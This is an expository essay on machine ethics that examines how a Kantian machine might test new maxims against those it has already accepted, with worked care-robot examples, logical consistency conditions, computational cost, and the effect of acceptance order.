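# Testing New Maxims Against Those a Kantian Machine Has Already Accepted

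## The proposal and its background

Machine ethics is the branch of artificial intelligence that tries to build machines that can reason about right and wrong and act on their conclusions. Some projects start from an existing moral theory. The theory of Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) appeals to programmers because it contains a procedure for testing principles of conduct. Kant's supreme moral principle, the categorical imperative, binds people regardless of what they want. The first of its several formulations, the Formula of Universal Law, allows people to act only on principles that they could at the same time will as laws for everyone.

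In *Prospects for a Kantian machine*, the philosopher Thomas Powers (2006) described three ways a computer might apply that formula. It could check a single principle for contradiction, reason from rules of thumb that have exceptions, or build a system of principles and judge each new one by its fit with the rest. The third is the most ambitious and the least worked out.

At the start of *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (2011), the reprint of his article in the collection *Machine Ethics*, Powers asks only whether a machine could exhibit "a simulacrum of ethical deliberation", and adds that a great many people may do no better. He describes the utilitarian tradition as essentially arithmetic, since it adds up the expected utility of each action for everyone affected and picks the largest total. He preferred Kant because a theory like Kant's yields rules, which a computer can handle.

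### Maxims and the universalization test

A maxim is an agent's principle of action, of the form "in these circumstances, do this act for this goal." Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, writes it as a triple (C, A, G), for circumstances, act and goal, following the Kant scholar Onora O'Neill. Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, drops the circumstances because an agent who can add them freely can tailor a maxim to pass any test. Singh keeps them but acknowledges this problem. A liar named John Doe could write his own name into the circumstances, and if only people named John Doe lied for money, their lies would still work.

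The standard example is the false promise. In Olson's version, Karli wants to travel but has no money, and she thinks of promising her friend Jan to repay a loan she does not intend to repay. With the circumstances put back in, her maxim is "when short of money, promise falsely to repay, in order to get money."

The universalization test is Kant's test of whether an agent could will a maxim as a law for everyone without contradiction. Karli first imagines a world in which everyone who needs money makes false promises to get it. She then places herself in that world, still acting on her own maxim, and finds a contradiction. Lenders there know that such promises won't be kept, so Jan does not believe her and she gets no money. She has willed her promise as a means of getting money and has also willed a world in which that means does not work. She therefore may not act on the maxim.

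Karli is asking whether she can will the universal law and her own action together. Olson warns against a common misreading, that she is asking whether she would *like* other people to behave as she does, which would be a version of the Golden Rule.

Philosophers still disagree about what sort of contradiction this is. On the logical reading, the practice of promising would die out, so nobody could even conceive of making a false promise. On the practical reading, the promise would become useless for its purpose. On the teleological reading, the contradiction is a clash with purposes that all rational agents supposedly have by nature. Singh and Olson both adopt the practical reading, largely because the logical one is hard to apply to acts such as killing, which do not depend on a convention and so remain conceivable however many people do them.

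On any of these readings, Karli's maxim is not contradictory by itself. It is a workable plan, and swindlers carry it out. Christine Korsgaard writes in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law* (1985) that a contradiction in the universalization of a maxim does not prove a contradiction in the maxim. She takes the formula to test whether the reasons in a maxim are sufficient reasons for acting. A program that searches the text of Karli's maxim for a contradiction will therefore not find one.

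### The logic that the proposal needs

A set of statements *implies* another statement if that statement must be true whenever everything in the set is true. A set is *consistent* if it implies no contradiction. A *knowledge base* is the store of statements from which a program draws conclusions. For a Kantian machine of Powers's last kind, it is useful to separate two stores. The *background facts* are the non-moral statements about the world that the machine uses to test maxims. The *accepted set* holds the maxims accepted so far and still in force. A *candidate maxim* is one that the machine has neither accepted nor refused.

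The false promise example shows how much the result depends on background facts. Olson's argument uses three: a promise to repay brings in money only if the lender believes it, lenders believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones, and at least one person besides Karli wants money to travel. Suppose everyone who wants travel money makes a false promise to repay. Then someone besides Karli makes one, so lenders believe no such promises, and none of them brings in money, including Karli's. But to act on her maxim, Karli must assume that her promise *will* bring in money, which contradicts this conclusion. Without the fact about what lenders believe, the contradiction can't be derived, and Karli's maxim passes the test.

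Consistency also matters to a machine because, in classical logic, a contradictory set of statements implies every statement. A program that held contradictory maxims and reasoned classically could derive any conclusion, including both that false promises are forbidden and that they are permitted.

Classical logic is also *monotonic*, which means that new premises can add conclusions but never remove one. Ordinary reasoning does not work like this. Jan hears Karli's promise and concludes that Karli will repay her. Then she learns that Karli has broken every such promise before, and she drops the conclusion, although none of her earlier beliefs about promises in general has turned out false. Her first conclusion was *defeasible*, meaning that further information could overturn it. Logics that allow for this are *non-monotonic*.

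### Powers's three views

Powers (2011) calls the three views "mere consistency", "commonsense practical reasoning" and "coherency" in the abstract of the reprint. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020), a survey of logic-based work in the field, describes them somewhat more fully.

On the consistency view, the machine considers each maxim on its own and classifies it as forbidden, permissible or obligatory. Dyoub and colleagues report that the natural tool for this is deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. In *Deontological Machine Ethics*, Powers (2005) grants that a consistency test on maxims can produce verdicts, but warns that it may be "vacuous" because it would forbid only obviously contradictory maxims.

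A maxim of repaying Jan and also not repaying her would fail at once, but nobody is tempted by that maxim, so a machine that rejected it would not have settled any real moral question. People are tempted by maxims like Karli's, and hers passes. Even its universal form, "everyone who needs money makes false promises," passes if the machine has no other information, because it describes a nasty world but not an impossible one. The contradiction appears only once the machine also has information about lenders and belief. Powers's 2005 abstract mentions a remedy of this general kind, adding a set of subsidiary maxims and other "buttressing" rules. His warning about vacuity comes after that suggestion, so he may not have thought the remedy sufficient. At a minimum, the value of the test then depends on which rules the programmer adds.

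The commonsense view deals with a different fault, which is that the rules people actually reason with have exceptions. Olson, citing Powers's 2006 article, notes that a practice such as promising survives occasional defeats, and that the standard logical expressions for "all" and "some" cannot capture this. Olson's own background facts show the difficulty. Taken literally, the rule that lenders believe promises only if nobody makes false ones means that a single false promise anywhere ends belief in every promise everywhere. Suppose that the machine learns of one real swindler. By the same rules no promise can now bring in money, an honest one included, and the machine has to forbid honest borrowing as self-defeating. (This is a derivation from Olson's rules. Olson makes only the general point, and proposes to add expressions for "few" and "most" in later work.)

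A default rule avoids the result. Dyoub and colleagues treat it as generally accepted that ethical rules are default rules, which tolerate exceptions, and they describe answer set programming as a suitable way to write them. In answer set programming, a rule's conclusion holds if certain conditions are true and certain others can safely be assumed false. The rule about lenders might then say that a lender believes a promise to repay if someone has made one and the lender has no sign that the promiser is lying. One known swindler defeats the rule only for that swindler's promises, so Karli's neighbours can still borrow. A world in which everyone in need promises falsely defeats the rule for all such promises. The false promise therefore still fails the universalization test, and honest borrowing survives. According to Dyoub and colleagues, the formalism intended in *Prospects for a Kantian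 Machine* was the default logic that Raymond Reiter published in 1980, and Reiter's paper is in its reference list.

Default rules let a machine withdraw a conclusion, but they don't specify what it should do when a rule it is considering adding conflicts with those it already has. The coherence view addresses this problem. Powers devotes one sentence of his abstract to it, writing that ethical deliberation follows a logic similar to that of belief revision, the theory of how a reasoner should change a body of beliefs when new information conflicts with it. Dyoub and colleagues add that the machine constructs a coherent system of maxims, and that Powers envisages an update procedure for adding another maxim to the system. They associate this with "bottom-up" construction, their term for approaches in which a moral outlook grows out of an agent's activity, as opposed to the "top-down" method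 of programming in a finished theory. The combination is unusual because the Formula of Universal Law is a strongly top-down principle.

An example, which is not Powers's own, may show the appeal of the proposal. Suppose the accepted set already contains this maxim: when I have promised to repay a loan, I will repay it, in order to keep faith with the lender. The new candidate is Karli's maxim, which has her promise to repay while intending not to. She cannot adopt both, since the accepted maxim has her repay whatever she has promised to repay. The machine can detect this clash without modelling a world in which everyone swindles, because the candidate contradicts a maxim already in the set. If Powers's worry was that the consistency test had too little to work on, a growing system of maxims is one way to give it more.

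Detecting a clash between maxims is easier than resolving it. The machine could refuse Karli's maxim, accept it and discard the maxim about repaying, or keep both and restrict one to cases where they don't conflict. Each option leaves a consistent set, so consistency is not enough to decide among them. Dyoub and colleagues say only that it is unclear how to carry out the update.

The comparison with belief revision does not by itself settle whether an older maxim should give way to a new one. Powers lists one book on belief revision among his references, Peter Gärdenfors's *Knowledge in Flux* (1988). When people revise their beliefs, they usually have some reason to accept the new belief, because it comes from something they have seen or learned. A candidate maxim is a proposal for how to act rather than a report of something learned, so there is no obvious reason to give up an older maxim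 for it.

Powers's abstract and the summary by Dyoub and colleagues also leave unsettled whether a candidate maxim must pass the universalization test as well as cohere with the accepted set. If coherence alone is enough, a machine that somehow started with Karli's maxim could accept others that cohere with it, and would have no Kantian ground for rejecting them.

### What researchers have implemented since

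Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, list Powers's three suggestions as deontic logic, non-monotonic logic and belief revision. They observe that he gives no details of a formalization and no implementation, and conclude that formalizing the first formulation "in effect remains an open problem". Their own program implements Kant's second formulation, which forbids treating a person merely as a means. It works from models of how actions causally affect people and uses none of the three logics Powers suggested.

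Two years later Dyoub and colleagues similarly judged that Powers's views remained abstract and that nobody had proposed an implementation of them. But their survey mentions researchers who formalized the categorical imperative in answer set programming, so work in the spirit of the commonsense view existed by then. Moshe Kroy had published a partial formalization of Kant's first two formulations in 1976, thirty years before Powers's article, though Olson thinks Kroy captured something closer to the Golden Rule.

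The 2018 verdict no longer holds for the universalization test itself. Singh implemented the test in 2022 in Isabelle, a program that constructs and checks logical proofs, and Olson followed in 2026 with a logic of purposes and causes, worked through in written proofs. Olson repeats Lindner and Bentzen's remark about the open problem and names Singh's paper as the one exception. Singh also responds directly to two of Powers's challenges. Singh addresses the need to automate non-monotonic reasoning with a logic in which obligations can lapse as the context changes, and the need to define the categorical imperative with the practical reading of "contradiction".

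Neither challenge concerns updating a system of maxims, and neither Singh's system nor Olson's has one to update. Both take a maxim that a person has already put into logical form, together with background facts chosen for the case, and return a verdict on that maxim. Singh and Olson both regard the supply of well-formed maxims as an unfinished part of the work. Sanwoolu (2025), in *Kantian deontology for AI*, proposes a source for them. Sanwoolu grants that AI systems lack practical judgement but argues that transformer models, the type of neural network behind today's language models, have a functionally equivalent mechanism for forming maxims that take account of the morally relevant facts. The argument is philosophical, and it leaves open what a machine should do with a candidate maxim that conflicts with maxims it already holds.

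The coherence view appears to have no published implementation as of October 2026. Olson reviews three related works, Kroy's formalization, Lindner and Bentzen's program and Singh's system, and none of them keeps a set of accepted maxims to test new ones against.

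## Testing a new maxim against the accepted ones

Singh's and Olson's systems each judge one maxim at a time, using a candidate maxim and some background facts as inputs. A coherence test would add the set of accepted maxims as a third input and return a verdict on whether the candidate coheres with them. "Coheres" could mean that the maxims and facts contain no contradiction, that the machine can act on all the maxims in every case that may arise, that it can will them all as universal laws at once, or that they support one another. A set of maxims can pass some of these tests and fail others.

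### How Singh and Olson test one maxim

In Singh's system, an agent *wills* a maxim if the agent does the maxim's act in every possible world where the maxim's circumstances hold. The maxim is *effective* if its goal comes about exactly when the agent wills it. A maxim that stops being effective once everyone wills it is not universalizable, and Singh's version of the Formula of Universal Law prohibits it.

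The system's verdict on a maxim can depend on the maxim's goal. A liar and a joker both say something false. Singh gives the system one fact about trust, which is that nobody believes a given falsehood if everyone utters it. A lie needs a believing listener to achieve its goal and a joke does not, so the system prohibits the lie and permits the joke.

Singh also had to exclude some maxims from the test. "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast" includes the act and the goal in the circumstances, and Singh found that applying the formula to such maxims makes the formula inconsistent. The system therefore tests only maxims whose circumstances imply neither the act nor the goal.

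Olson writes a maxim as For(act, purpose). Someone who acts on it does the act, wills the purpose, and must take the act to be a cause of the purpose. Let M be the maxim of an agent a, UL(M) its universal law, and Γ the background facts. Olson's rule is then:

M is permissible if and only if Γ, Wills(a, UL(M)) ∧ Wills(a, M) ⊬ ⊥

The right-hand side means that no contradiction follows from the background facts and the assumption that the agent wills both the universal law and the maxim. Neither the rule nor Singh's test includes the agent's other maxims.

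### A care robot with three maxims

Consider a hypothetical robot in a care home, with these maxims:

- Log: when a resident says something to me, I will enter it in the log, in order to keep an accurate record.
- Show: when a resident's family asks for the log, I will show it to them, in order to keep them informed.
- Confide: when a resident tells me something in confidence, I will show it to nobody, in order to keep the resident's trust.

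Suppose the robot has accepted Log and Show and is now testing Confide. The relevant background facts are that anything a resident confides is also something the resident says, and that anyone who sees the log sees every entry in it.

The robot might start by comparing Confide with each accepted maxim. Confide is compatible with Log, because the robot can log a confided remark and then refuse to show anyone the log. It is compatible with Show, because the robot can leave the remark out of the log and show the rest. Log and Show are also compatible, because together they result in the family reading the remark, which neither maxim forbids. The robot therefore finds no conflict when it compares the maxims in pairs.

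Suppose a resident called Ruth tells the robot in confidence that she has stopped taking her pills, and her daughter later asks for the log. Log requires the robot to record the remark, Show requires it to show the daughter the log, and Confide forbids it to show the remark to anyone, so it can't follow all three. The robot must check the candidate against the accepted set as a whole to find this clash, and it must do so in advance, because the remark is already in the log by the time the daughter asks.

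The test needs to identify which maxims clash and in what case, because the robot has to decide what to change. A verdict of only "accept" or "refuse" would not help much with that decision.

Olson's rule looks easy to extend to this problem. For each accepted maxim, add the assumption that the agent wills it, and look for a contradiction as before. But this would miss the clash between Log, Show and Confide. Olson's logic has one rule that nobody wills both a thing and its opposite, and another that whoever wills a thing wills whatever it implies. Together these expose any two maxims that conflict. What the logic lacks is a rule for combining several things that an agent wills separately into one thing that the agent wills, and without it a three-way clash produces no contradiction. Olson's own test never needs such a rule, because it only compares a maxim with its universal law. One repair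 is to assume that the agent wills a single long conjunction of all the maxims. (The gap and the repair are both derivations from Olson's published rules. Olson does not discuss testing a set.)

Olson's maxims also leave out circumstances. Without them, Show would become a plan to show the family the log whether or not they ask, and the robot would find a clash even in a home where the family never asks. Singh's format suits this task better, although it is open to the tailoring objection.

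### Logical consistency

The weakest requirement is that the candidate, the accepted set and the background facts together contain no contradiction. It is weak because most maxims are conditional. Suppose the robot must stay with a resident if one falls, and must go to the exit if the fire alarm sounds. It can't do both at once, but the two duties and this fact don't contradict each other. They imply only that no resident ever falls while the alarm is sounding, and the contradiction appears when somebody does.

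Singh's definition of willing has the same consequence. If the robot willed both maxims in Singh's sense, no possible world would contain a fall during a fire alarm. But the robot can't prevent falls by adopting policies about them. A machine that relied on this inference would conclude that the case it most needs to prepare for can't happen.

Even an outright conflict of duties need not be a contradiction in classical logic. "The robot has a duty to show the log" and "the robot has a duty not to show the log" can both be true, because neither is the negation of the other. A logician who wants them to conflict formally has to add a principle that makes them inconsistent. Payette (2018), in *Normative Consistency*, starts from Georg Henrik von Wright's and Charles Hamblin's accounts of what makes norms inconsistent and shows how to treat the problem in a logic of action.

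Singh made "obligations never contradict" one of the tests that a formalization of Kant should pass. Singh's system passes it, but Kroy's formalization and the underlying deontic logic without Kant's formula both fail. The property follows if two separate duties always amount to one duty to do both things, since nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. If a machine has many maxims and some of them impose conflicting duties in a real case, this property makes its knowledge base contradictory, so that it implies every statement. The machine therefore needs to detect such conflicts before they arise.

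Under Žarnić's two consistency conditions for norms, a permission can conflict with a duty but not with another permission. The first condition rules out a duty to do something alongside a duty not to do it, and the second rules out a duty to do something alongside a permission not to do it. The robot can therefore consistently have permission to spend a free hour reading to Ruth and permission to spend it watering the plants, although it has time for only one.

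Passing the universalization test shows only that a maxim is permissible. A machine that stored each successful maxim with the label "permissible" would never find a conflict between them. The coherence test can reveal a conflict only if the accepted set contains maxims that the machine has committed itself to acting on. This fits Singh's verbal explanation of willing a maxim as adopting it as a principle to live by.

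Maxims that pass the universalization test are still worth checking for contradictions. In *How Reason Causes Action*, Adrian Piper describes a maxim of feeding an addiction to gumdrops by denying it. She argues that a community in which everyone did this is possible, so the maxim is universalizable. But it contradicts itself, because it both asserts and denies the addiction. Karli's false promise is the reverse case, since it is consistent but not universalizable.

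### Acting on all the maxims together

A stronger requirement is that in every combination of circumstances that may arise, the machine can act in a way that satisfies every maxim that applies. Log, Show and Confide fail this requirement because of cases like Ruth's. A programmer can turn the requirement into a check for contradictions by adding the background fact that a resident may confide something and a family may then ask for the log. The contradiction then appears before any resident has confided anything.

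Hooker and Kim's *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* already contains nearly the same check. It writes an action plan as a set of conditions and an act. One agent's plan interferes with the plans of a group of other agents if all the conditions could hold at once and the first agent's act would stop the others from carrying out all of theirs. The paper uses this test to define violations of autonomy. If someone plans to cross the street when no cars are coming, pulling them back from an empty street interferes with their plan, but pulling them out of the path of a car they haven't noticed does not, because they planned to cross only if no cars were coming.

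Hooker and Kim's definition requires the plans to belong to different agents. Without that restriction, it becomes a test of one agent's maxims against each other. This test would detect the conflict in Ruth's case because it checks all the plans together rather than in pairs.

Kantians have their own reasons for wanting an agent's plans to fit together. In *Consistency in action* (1990), O'Neill explains how an agent can be inconsistent in ways that go beyond a contradiction in a single maxim. Banham summarizes her principles of rational intending in *O'Neill and Kant on Rational Willing* (2012). On these principles, a rational agent intends the indispensable means to an aim, intends means sufficient for it, and looks for such means if none are available. The agent's specific intentions must also be consistent with one another, and their foreseeable results must not conflict with the underlying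 aim.

O'Neill's demand for mutual consistency comes closest to a coherence test, but it is narrower. As Piper quotes it, it covers the intentions that people adopt "in acting on a given maxim in a certain context". A robot would violate it by planning, under Confide alone, both to hide Ruth's remark and to read it aloud. The clash between Log, Show and Confide involves three maxims, so the principle has to be extended to cover it. The extension seems reasonable. If an agent can't rationally intend both to show an entry and to withhold it, dividing those intentions between two maxims doesn't make them any easier to carry out.

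### Universalizing the maxims together

Some maxims pass the universalization test separately but fail it together. Suppose Karli adopts two maxims about sick neighbours. She will give them no time, to keep her evenings free, and no money, to keep her savings. If nobody gave time, donations could still pay for nurses, and if nobody gave money, neighbours could still sit with the sick. But if nobody gave either, the sick would get no help, including Karli when she falls sick herself.

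Olson proves that a maxim of never helping anyone is impermissible, on the grounds that every agent needs help from others to stay alive. The same argument applies to Karli's two maxims together, although neither fails alone, assuming that either time or money would be enough help. The requirement about joint action doesn't exclude this pair, because one person can easily be stingy with both time and money, so the fault can be found only by universalizing the maxims together.

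The literature on single maxims offers some basis for such a test. Kleingeld (2017), in *Contradiction and Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, emphasizes the words "at the same time" in Kant's formula. On her reading, an agent must be able to will a maxim as her own and simultaneously will it as a universal law. An agent with several maxims also wills all of them at the same time, so it is natural to ask whether she can will all the corresponding universal laws together. This question extends Kleingeld's point, which concerns one maxim and its own law.

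The standard test also depends partly on things other than the maxim. Millgram (2003), in *Does the Categorical Imperative Give Rise to a Contradiction in the Will?*, explains that a maxim whose purpose survives universalization still fails if the resulting world would frustrate intentions that every human agent is bound to have, such as the intention to remain able to pursue one's ends. A coherence test would also compare the maxim with others the agent happens to have adopted.

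### Mutual support

In the theory of knowledge, coherence usually means more than an absence of conflict. *Coherentism* quotes the philosopher Keith Lehrer's formula that justification is "a reciprocal relation of coherence among beliefs". Applied to maxims, this would mean that the maxims in the set support one another. Log supports Show because there would be nothing to show without a log, and Show supports Log by giving the record a use.

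*Coherence and Models for Moral Theorizing* (2014) similarly treats consistency as only the first of three conditions for a coherent moral theory. Such a theory also has to cover its subject systematically, without gaps. The paper discusses Henry Sidgwick, who thought utilitarianism and rational egoism were each coherent but practical reason as a whole was not, because it lacked an overarching principle.

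Support need not be mutual. *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle, 1992) contrasts the coherence approach with a "foundations" approach, on which a rational agent holds a belief only if it has a satisfactory justification for it. Whether mutual or one-way, support is a demanding condition for admitting a maxim. Confide gets no support from Log or Show, though many people would think it the most important of the three. A maxim of humming while watering the plants gets none either, and there is no moral reason to refuse it. Support is probably more useful for comparing whole sets of maxims than as a requirement for every candidate. Computational models make this kind of comparison when they treat coherence as a quantity to maximize.

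### Where the first maxims come from

A machine that has not yet accepted any maxims has nothing to test its first one against. If coherence means freedom from conflict, the machine can start with almost any maxim, since only self-defeating ones are excluded. If coherence requires support from maxims already accepted, the machine can never accept a first maxim.

A bad starting set of maxims can also be coherent. Suppose another care robot begins with these two: when a resident complains, I will sedate the resident, in order to keep the ward quiet; when the family asks how the resident is, I will say that all is well, in order to keep them from visiting. The robot can act on both in every case. They also support each other, since sedated residents don't contradict the story and families who stay away don't notice the sedation. If someone then proposes a maxim of telling families the truth,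 it conflicts with the accepted set, and a robot that always favored its older maxims would reject it.

This is a familiar problem for theories that centre ethics on consistency. *Explaining the Virtue of Consistency* (2021) observes that even Kant's most dedicated supporters see difficulties in basing claims about agency and action on such a purely formal notion.

The obvious reply is that each maxim must also pass the universalization test before the machine compares it with any others. The lie to the family then fails for the same reason as Karli's promise. If every carer always said that all was well, families would stop believing it, and the lie would no longer keep them away. The sedation maxim fails by the Kantian argument against violence. If people sedated anyone who got in their way, nobody could count on carrying out their own plans.

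These verdicts still depend on the background facts. Millgram points out that airlines publish schedules they know they can't keep, and passengers go on believing them. A robot with accurate data about families might find that they too keep believing reassuring reports, however often carers lie, and it would then permit the lie. Millgram says the Kantian can either accept the psychological facts, whatever they are, or treat the premise about what people believe as a claim about what rational people *should* believe. He finds the second option closer to Kant's spirit. Under that option, a programmer would have to store facts about ideal reasoners, which surveys of real families can't supply.

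The argument against violence raises a problem specific to machines. Millgram notes that the argument relies on deep facts about *human* agents, who are easy to injure and can't manage alone. It would not work for cartoon characters who get up unharmed after a rock falls on them. Nobody can sedate a robot, so if the robot tests the sedation maxim with true facts about itself, universal sedation may not threaten its plans.

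Hooker and Kim avoid this problem by treating the human programmer as the agent and asking whether that person could ethically put the rule into the machine. The programmer can be sedated, so the argument applies again. Their autonomy principle gives a second reason to refuse the maxim, because they list suppressing another person's rational faculties as a violation of autonomy. *Rightful Machines and Dilemmas* proposes that builders concentrate on what Kant called duties of right, under which an action is acceptable if it can coexist with everyone else's freedom under a universal law. By that standard too, the objection to sedation is its effect on the residents, so the robot's own invulnerability is irrelevant.

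Millgram has a more radical objection to relying on the universalization test. The policy of acting only on maxims that pass the test is itself a maxim, and he argues that it fails the test. If everyone adopted it, everyone would act on exceptionless policies, so nobody would ever make an exception for anyone else. Yet people's plans regularly depend on such exceptions. His small example is a car park guard in Milan who would not let him stop to unload his bags without a permit. A defender might say that a sensible parking policy would already allow for unloading, so no exception is needed. Millgram expects resistance to counting such cases as genuine exceptions, and gives two counterarguments. If the defender is right, a Kantian machine will need a way to write such allowances into its maxims.

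Even with these problems, the universalization test lets the machine refuse some wicked maxims when the accepted set is empty, which consistency alone can't do. The machine still needs the coherence test, because Log, Show and Confide could each pass the universalization test and still clash. It makes sense to run both, starting with the universalization test, because its verdict on a single maxim doesn't depend on what the machine has already accepted. The result of the coherence test can depend on the order in which candidates arrive.

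### The cost of checking

Checking consistency is harder in some logics than in others. In propositional logic, the machine works with a fixed list of simple statements, such as "Ruth's remark is in the log", each of which is either true or false. A set of sentences built from these statements is consistent if at least one combination of truth values makes every sentence in the set true. With n statements there are 2ⁿ combinations, so thirty statements give about a billion. The problem is NP-complete, so a proposed solution is easy to verify, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. Modern solvers still handle many practical problems with very large numbers of statements.

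Checking only pairs of maxims would miss clashes like the one in Ruth's case, though it would take less computation. A hundred maxims form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and larger groups can clash as well. The machine can check the whole set at once instead of checking every group, because if the whole set is consistent, so is every part of it. It needs to check smaller groups only when the whole set fails, to find which maxims are responsible.

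The requirement about joint action takes more computation to check. The machine must show that for every possible combination of circumstances, some course of action satisfies all the maxims. As far as anyone knows, questions of this form are harder in general than finding a single consistent combination.

First-order logic adds expressions such as "every resident" and "some remark", which maxims like Log and Confide need if the machine can't list all the residents and remarks in advance. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every set of first-order statements, whether it is consistent. A systematic search for a proof will eventually find a contradiction if there is one, but it may run forever if the set is consistent.

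This affects Olson's system because its logic contains first-order logic and makes a maxim permissible when no contradiction follows. Given enough time, a program could therefore confirm that a maxim is forbidden, but there is no general method for confirming that one is permissible. Olson's three worked proofs fit this pattern, since each shows that a maxim is impermissible. A duty to help others follows from the last one. Olson argues informally, without a proof, that a surgeon may cut into a willing patient.

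A working machine would have to stop searching for a contradiction at some point and either accept or refuse the candidate maxim. Accepting may let in a maxim whose contradiction takes a long time to find, but refusing will turn away harmless maxims. Olson's default assumption, that a maxim is impermissible unless the system can prove it permissible, favours refusal.

A program can sometimes show directly that a set of statements is consistent by constructing a small example in which all of them are true. Singh did this for the Formula of Universal Law using Nitpick, a tool that searches for such examples. Nitpick found one with a single possible world and two people. This shows that the formula is consistent with the underlying logic, but not that any particular collection of maxims is consistent.

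A care home also has a finite number of residents, relatives and log entries, so a programmer can replace "every resident" with a list of names and turn the problem back into propositional logic. For 1,000 entries and 60 people, "the robot shows this entry to this person" becomes 60,000 separate statements, which does not by itself put the problem beyond a modern solver. The answer holds only for the people and entries on the list, so the robot would have to run the check again when a new resident moved in.

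## How the order of acceptance changes the result

Programmers, residents and families propose candidate maxims to a machine over time. The simplest way to build an accepted set is to consider the candidates in order of arrival, accept each one that is consistent with the background facts and the maxims already accepted, and permanently reject the rest. The background facts include awkward cases that may arise, so maxims count as inconsistent if the machine can't act on them together in those cases.

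Powers does not mention order in his abstract. The proofs and probabilities that follow are derivations from standard logic and do not come from him or from later work on Kantian machines.

### Accepting maxims one at a time

Let K be the background facts, which are themselves consistent, and let m₁, m₂, …, mₙ be the candidates in order of arrival. The accepted set A starts empty. When candidate mᵢ arrives, the machine applies this rule:

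- If K, A and mᵢ are consistent together, add mᵢ to A.
- Otherwise, leave A as it is.

Once the machine has tested every candidate, A is a *maximal consistent subset* of the candidates, meaning that A is consistent with K and that adding any refused candidate would produce a contradiction. A is consistent with K because the machine never adds a maxim that would cause a contradiction. A is maximal because each refused candidate contradicted K together with the maxims accepted before it. Those maxims are all still in A, and in classical logic extra premises never remove a contradiction, so the candidate also contradicts K together with the final A.

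Every maximal consistent subset also results from some order of arrival. If the subset's members arrive before all the other candidates, the machine accepts them all and then refuses the rest. The consistency test therefore determines which accepted sets are possible, and the order of arrival determines which of these the machine ends up with.

Logicians use the same construction to prove Lindenbaum's lemma, which states that every consistent set of sentences is part of a maximal consistent one. The proof goes through a list of all the sentences in the language, adding to the set each one that causes no contradiction. Listing the sentences in a different order can produce a different maximal set. The order doesn't matter for the lemma, which states only that at least one such set exists, but it matters to a care home because its robot acts on the particular set of maxims it has accepted.

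The proof that A is maximal does not apply to the default rules of Powers's commonsense view. A new maxim can defeat a default, so a candidate that previously caused a contradiction may later cause none. A machine that permanently rejects candidates would not detect this change.

The care robot's maxims about recording remarks (Log), showing families the log (Show) and keeping confidences (Confide) make the effect of order easy to see. Any two are consistent, but all three together are not. The robot therefore accepts whichever two arrive first and refuses the last. The six possible orders lead to three accepted sets, with two orders for each:

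| Last to arrive | Accepted set | What happens when Ruth's daughter asks for the log |
|---|---|---|
| Confide | Log, Show | She reads that Ruth has stopped taking her pills. |
| Show | Log, Confide | The robot has recorded the remark and keeps the log from her. |
| Log | Show, Confide | She sees a log from which the robot has left the remark out. |

A care home could have reasons for preferring any of these policies, but the robot has none, because it would have accepted the maxim it refused if it had tested that maxim a little earlier.

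The effect can also be much larger than the loss of one maxim. Suppose one candidate, Door, is "When a resident's door is closed, I will stay outside, in order to respect the resident's privacy." Nine other candidates, such as answering call bells and delivering meals, each sometimes require the robot to go through a closed door, and none of the nine conflicts with another. If Door arrives first, the robot accepts it and refuses the other nine; otherwise, it refuses Door and eventually accepts all nine.

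In a random order, each of the ten maxims is equally likely to come first, so the machine accepts Door with probability 1/10. In general, it accepts a maxim that conflicts with each of k mutually compatible maxims with probability 1/(k + 1), and that maxim then excludes all k. Real orders are seldom random, though. A cautious programmer would probably enter broad prohibitions first, and the machine would then accept Door every time.

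### When order makes no difference

A list of candidates gives the same accepted set in every order exactly when all the candidates that are individually consistent with the background facts are also consistent with them together.

Let S be the set of candidates that are individually consistent with K. The machine refuses every candidate outside S, no matter when it arrives, because that candidate contradicts K by itself.

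Suppose first that S is jointly consistent with K. Whenever a member of S arrives, the accepted set contains only other members of S, so adding the new one causes no contradiction and the machine accepts it. The final set is therefore S, whatever order its members arrive in.

Now suppose instead that the final set is the same in every order. The machine would accept any member of S that arrived first, so each member is in the final set for at least one order. Since the final set never varies, it contains every member of S. The final set is consistent with K, so S is too.

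Given this result, a coherence test can hardly be both useful and independent of order. To be useful, comparison with the accepted set must sometimes lead the machine to refuse a candidate that is consistent with the facts by itself. But if there is even one such refusal, some other order would have produced a different accepted set. A programmer can't remove the problem by writing the one-by-one procedure more carefully, because the machine needs a different rule for settling conflicts.

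### Earliest, latest or highest-ranked

When maxims conflict, the one-by-one procedure keeps the earlier ones. A programmer could instead have the machine accept each new candidate that is consistent with the facts and delete older maxims where necessary to keep the set consistent. If Confide arrives after Log and Show, the machine has to delete one of the older two, and the rule doesn't specify which. Theories of belief revision deal with that choice. If the machine deletes the oldest, it always loses the first of the three to arrive instead of the last.

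Deletion can also leave the accepted set smaller than it needs to be. Suppose a robot on night duty considers these maxims:

- Quiet: when a resident is asleep, I will stay out of the room, in order not to wake the resident.
- Rounds: every hour, I will go into each room, in order to check on the resident.
- Desk: throughout the night, I will stay at the front desk, in order to answer the telephone.

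Rounds conflicts with Quiet and with Desk, but Quiet and Desk are compatible. If the maxims arrive in the order Quiet, Rounds, Desk, and each new maxim replaces any that conflict with it, Rounds replaces Quiet and then Desk replaces Rounds. The robot ends up with Desk alone, although it could now follow Quiet as well.

A fixed ranking does not depend on when each maxim was accepted. Gerhard Brewka proposed one version, called *preferred subtheories*, in 1989 for default reasoning, in which one collection of default rules can support several incompatible sets of conclusions. The retrospective *Twenty-Five Years of Preferred Subtheories* describes his argument that ranking the rules is a natural and efficient way to choose among these sets, and lists judgment aggregation and voting among the idea's later uses.

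To apply Brewka's idea to maxims, a programmer sorts the candidates into ranked levels. The machine takes a maximal consistent subset of the top level, adds as many maxims from the next level as it can without contradiction, and continues down the levels. If each level contains only one maxim, this is the one-by-one procedure run in order of rank, and the result doesn't depend on the order in which the maxims arrive.

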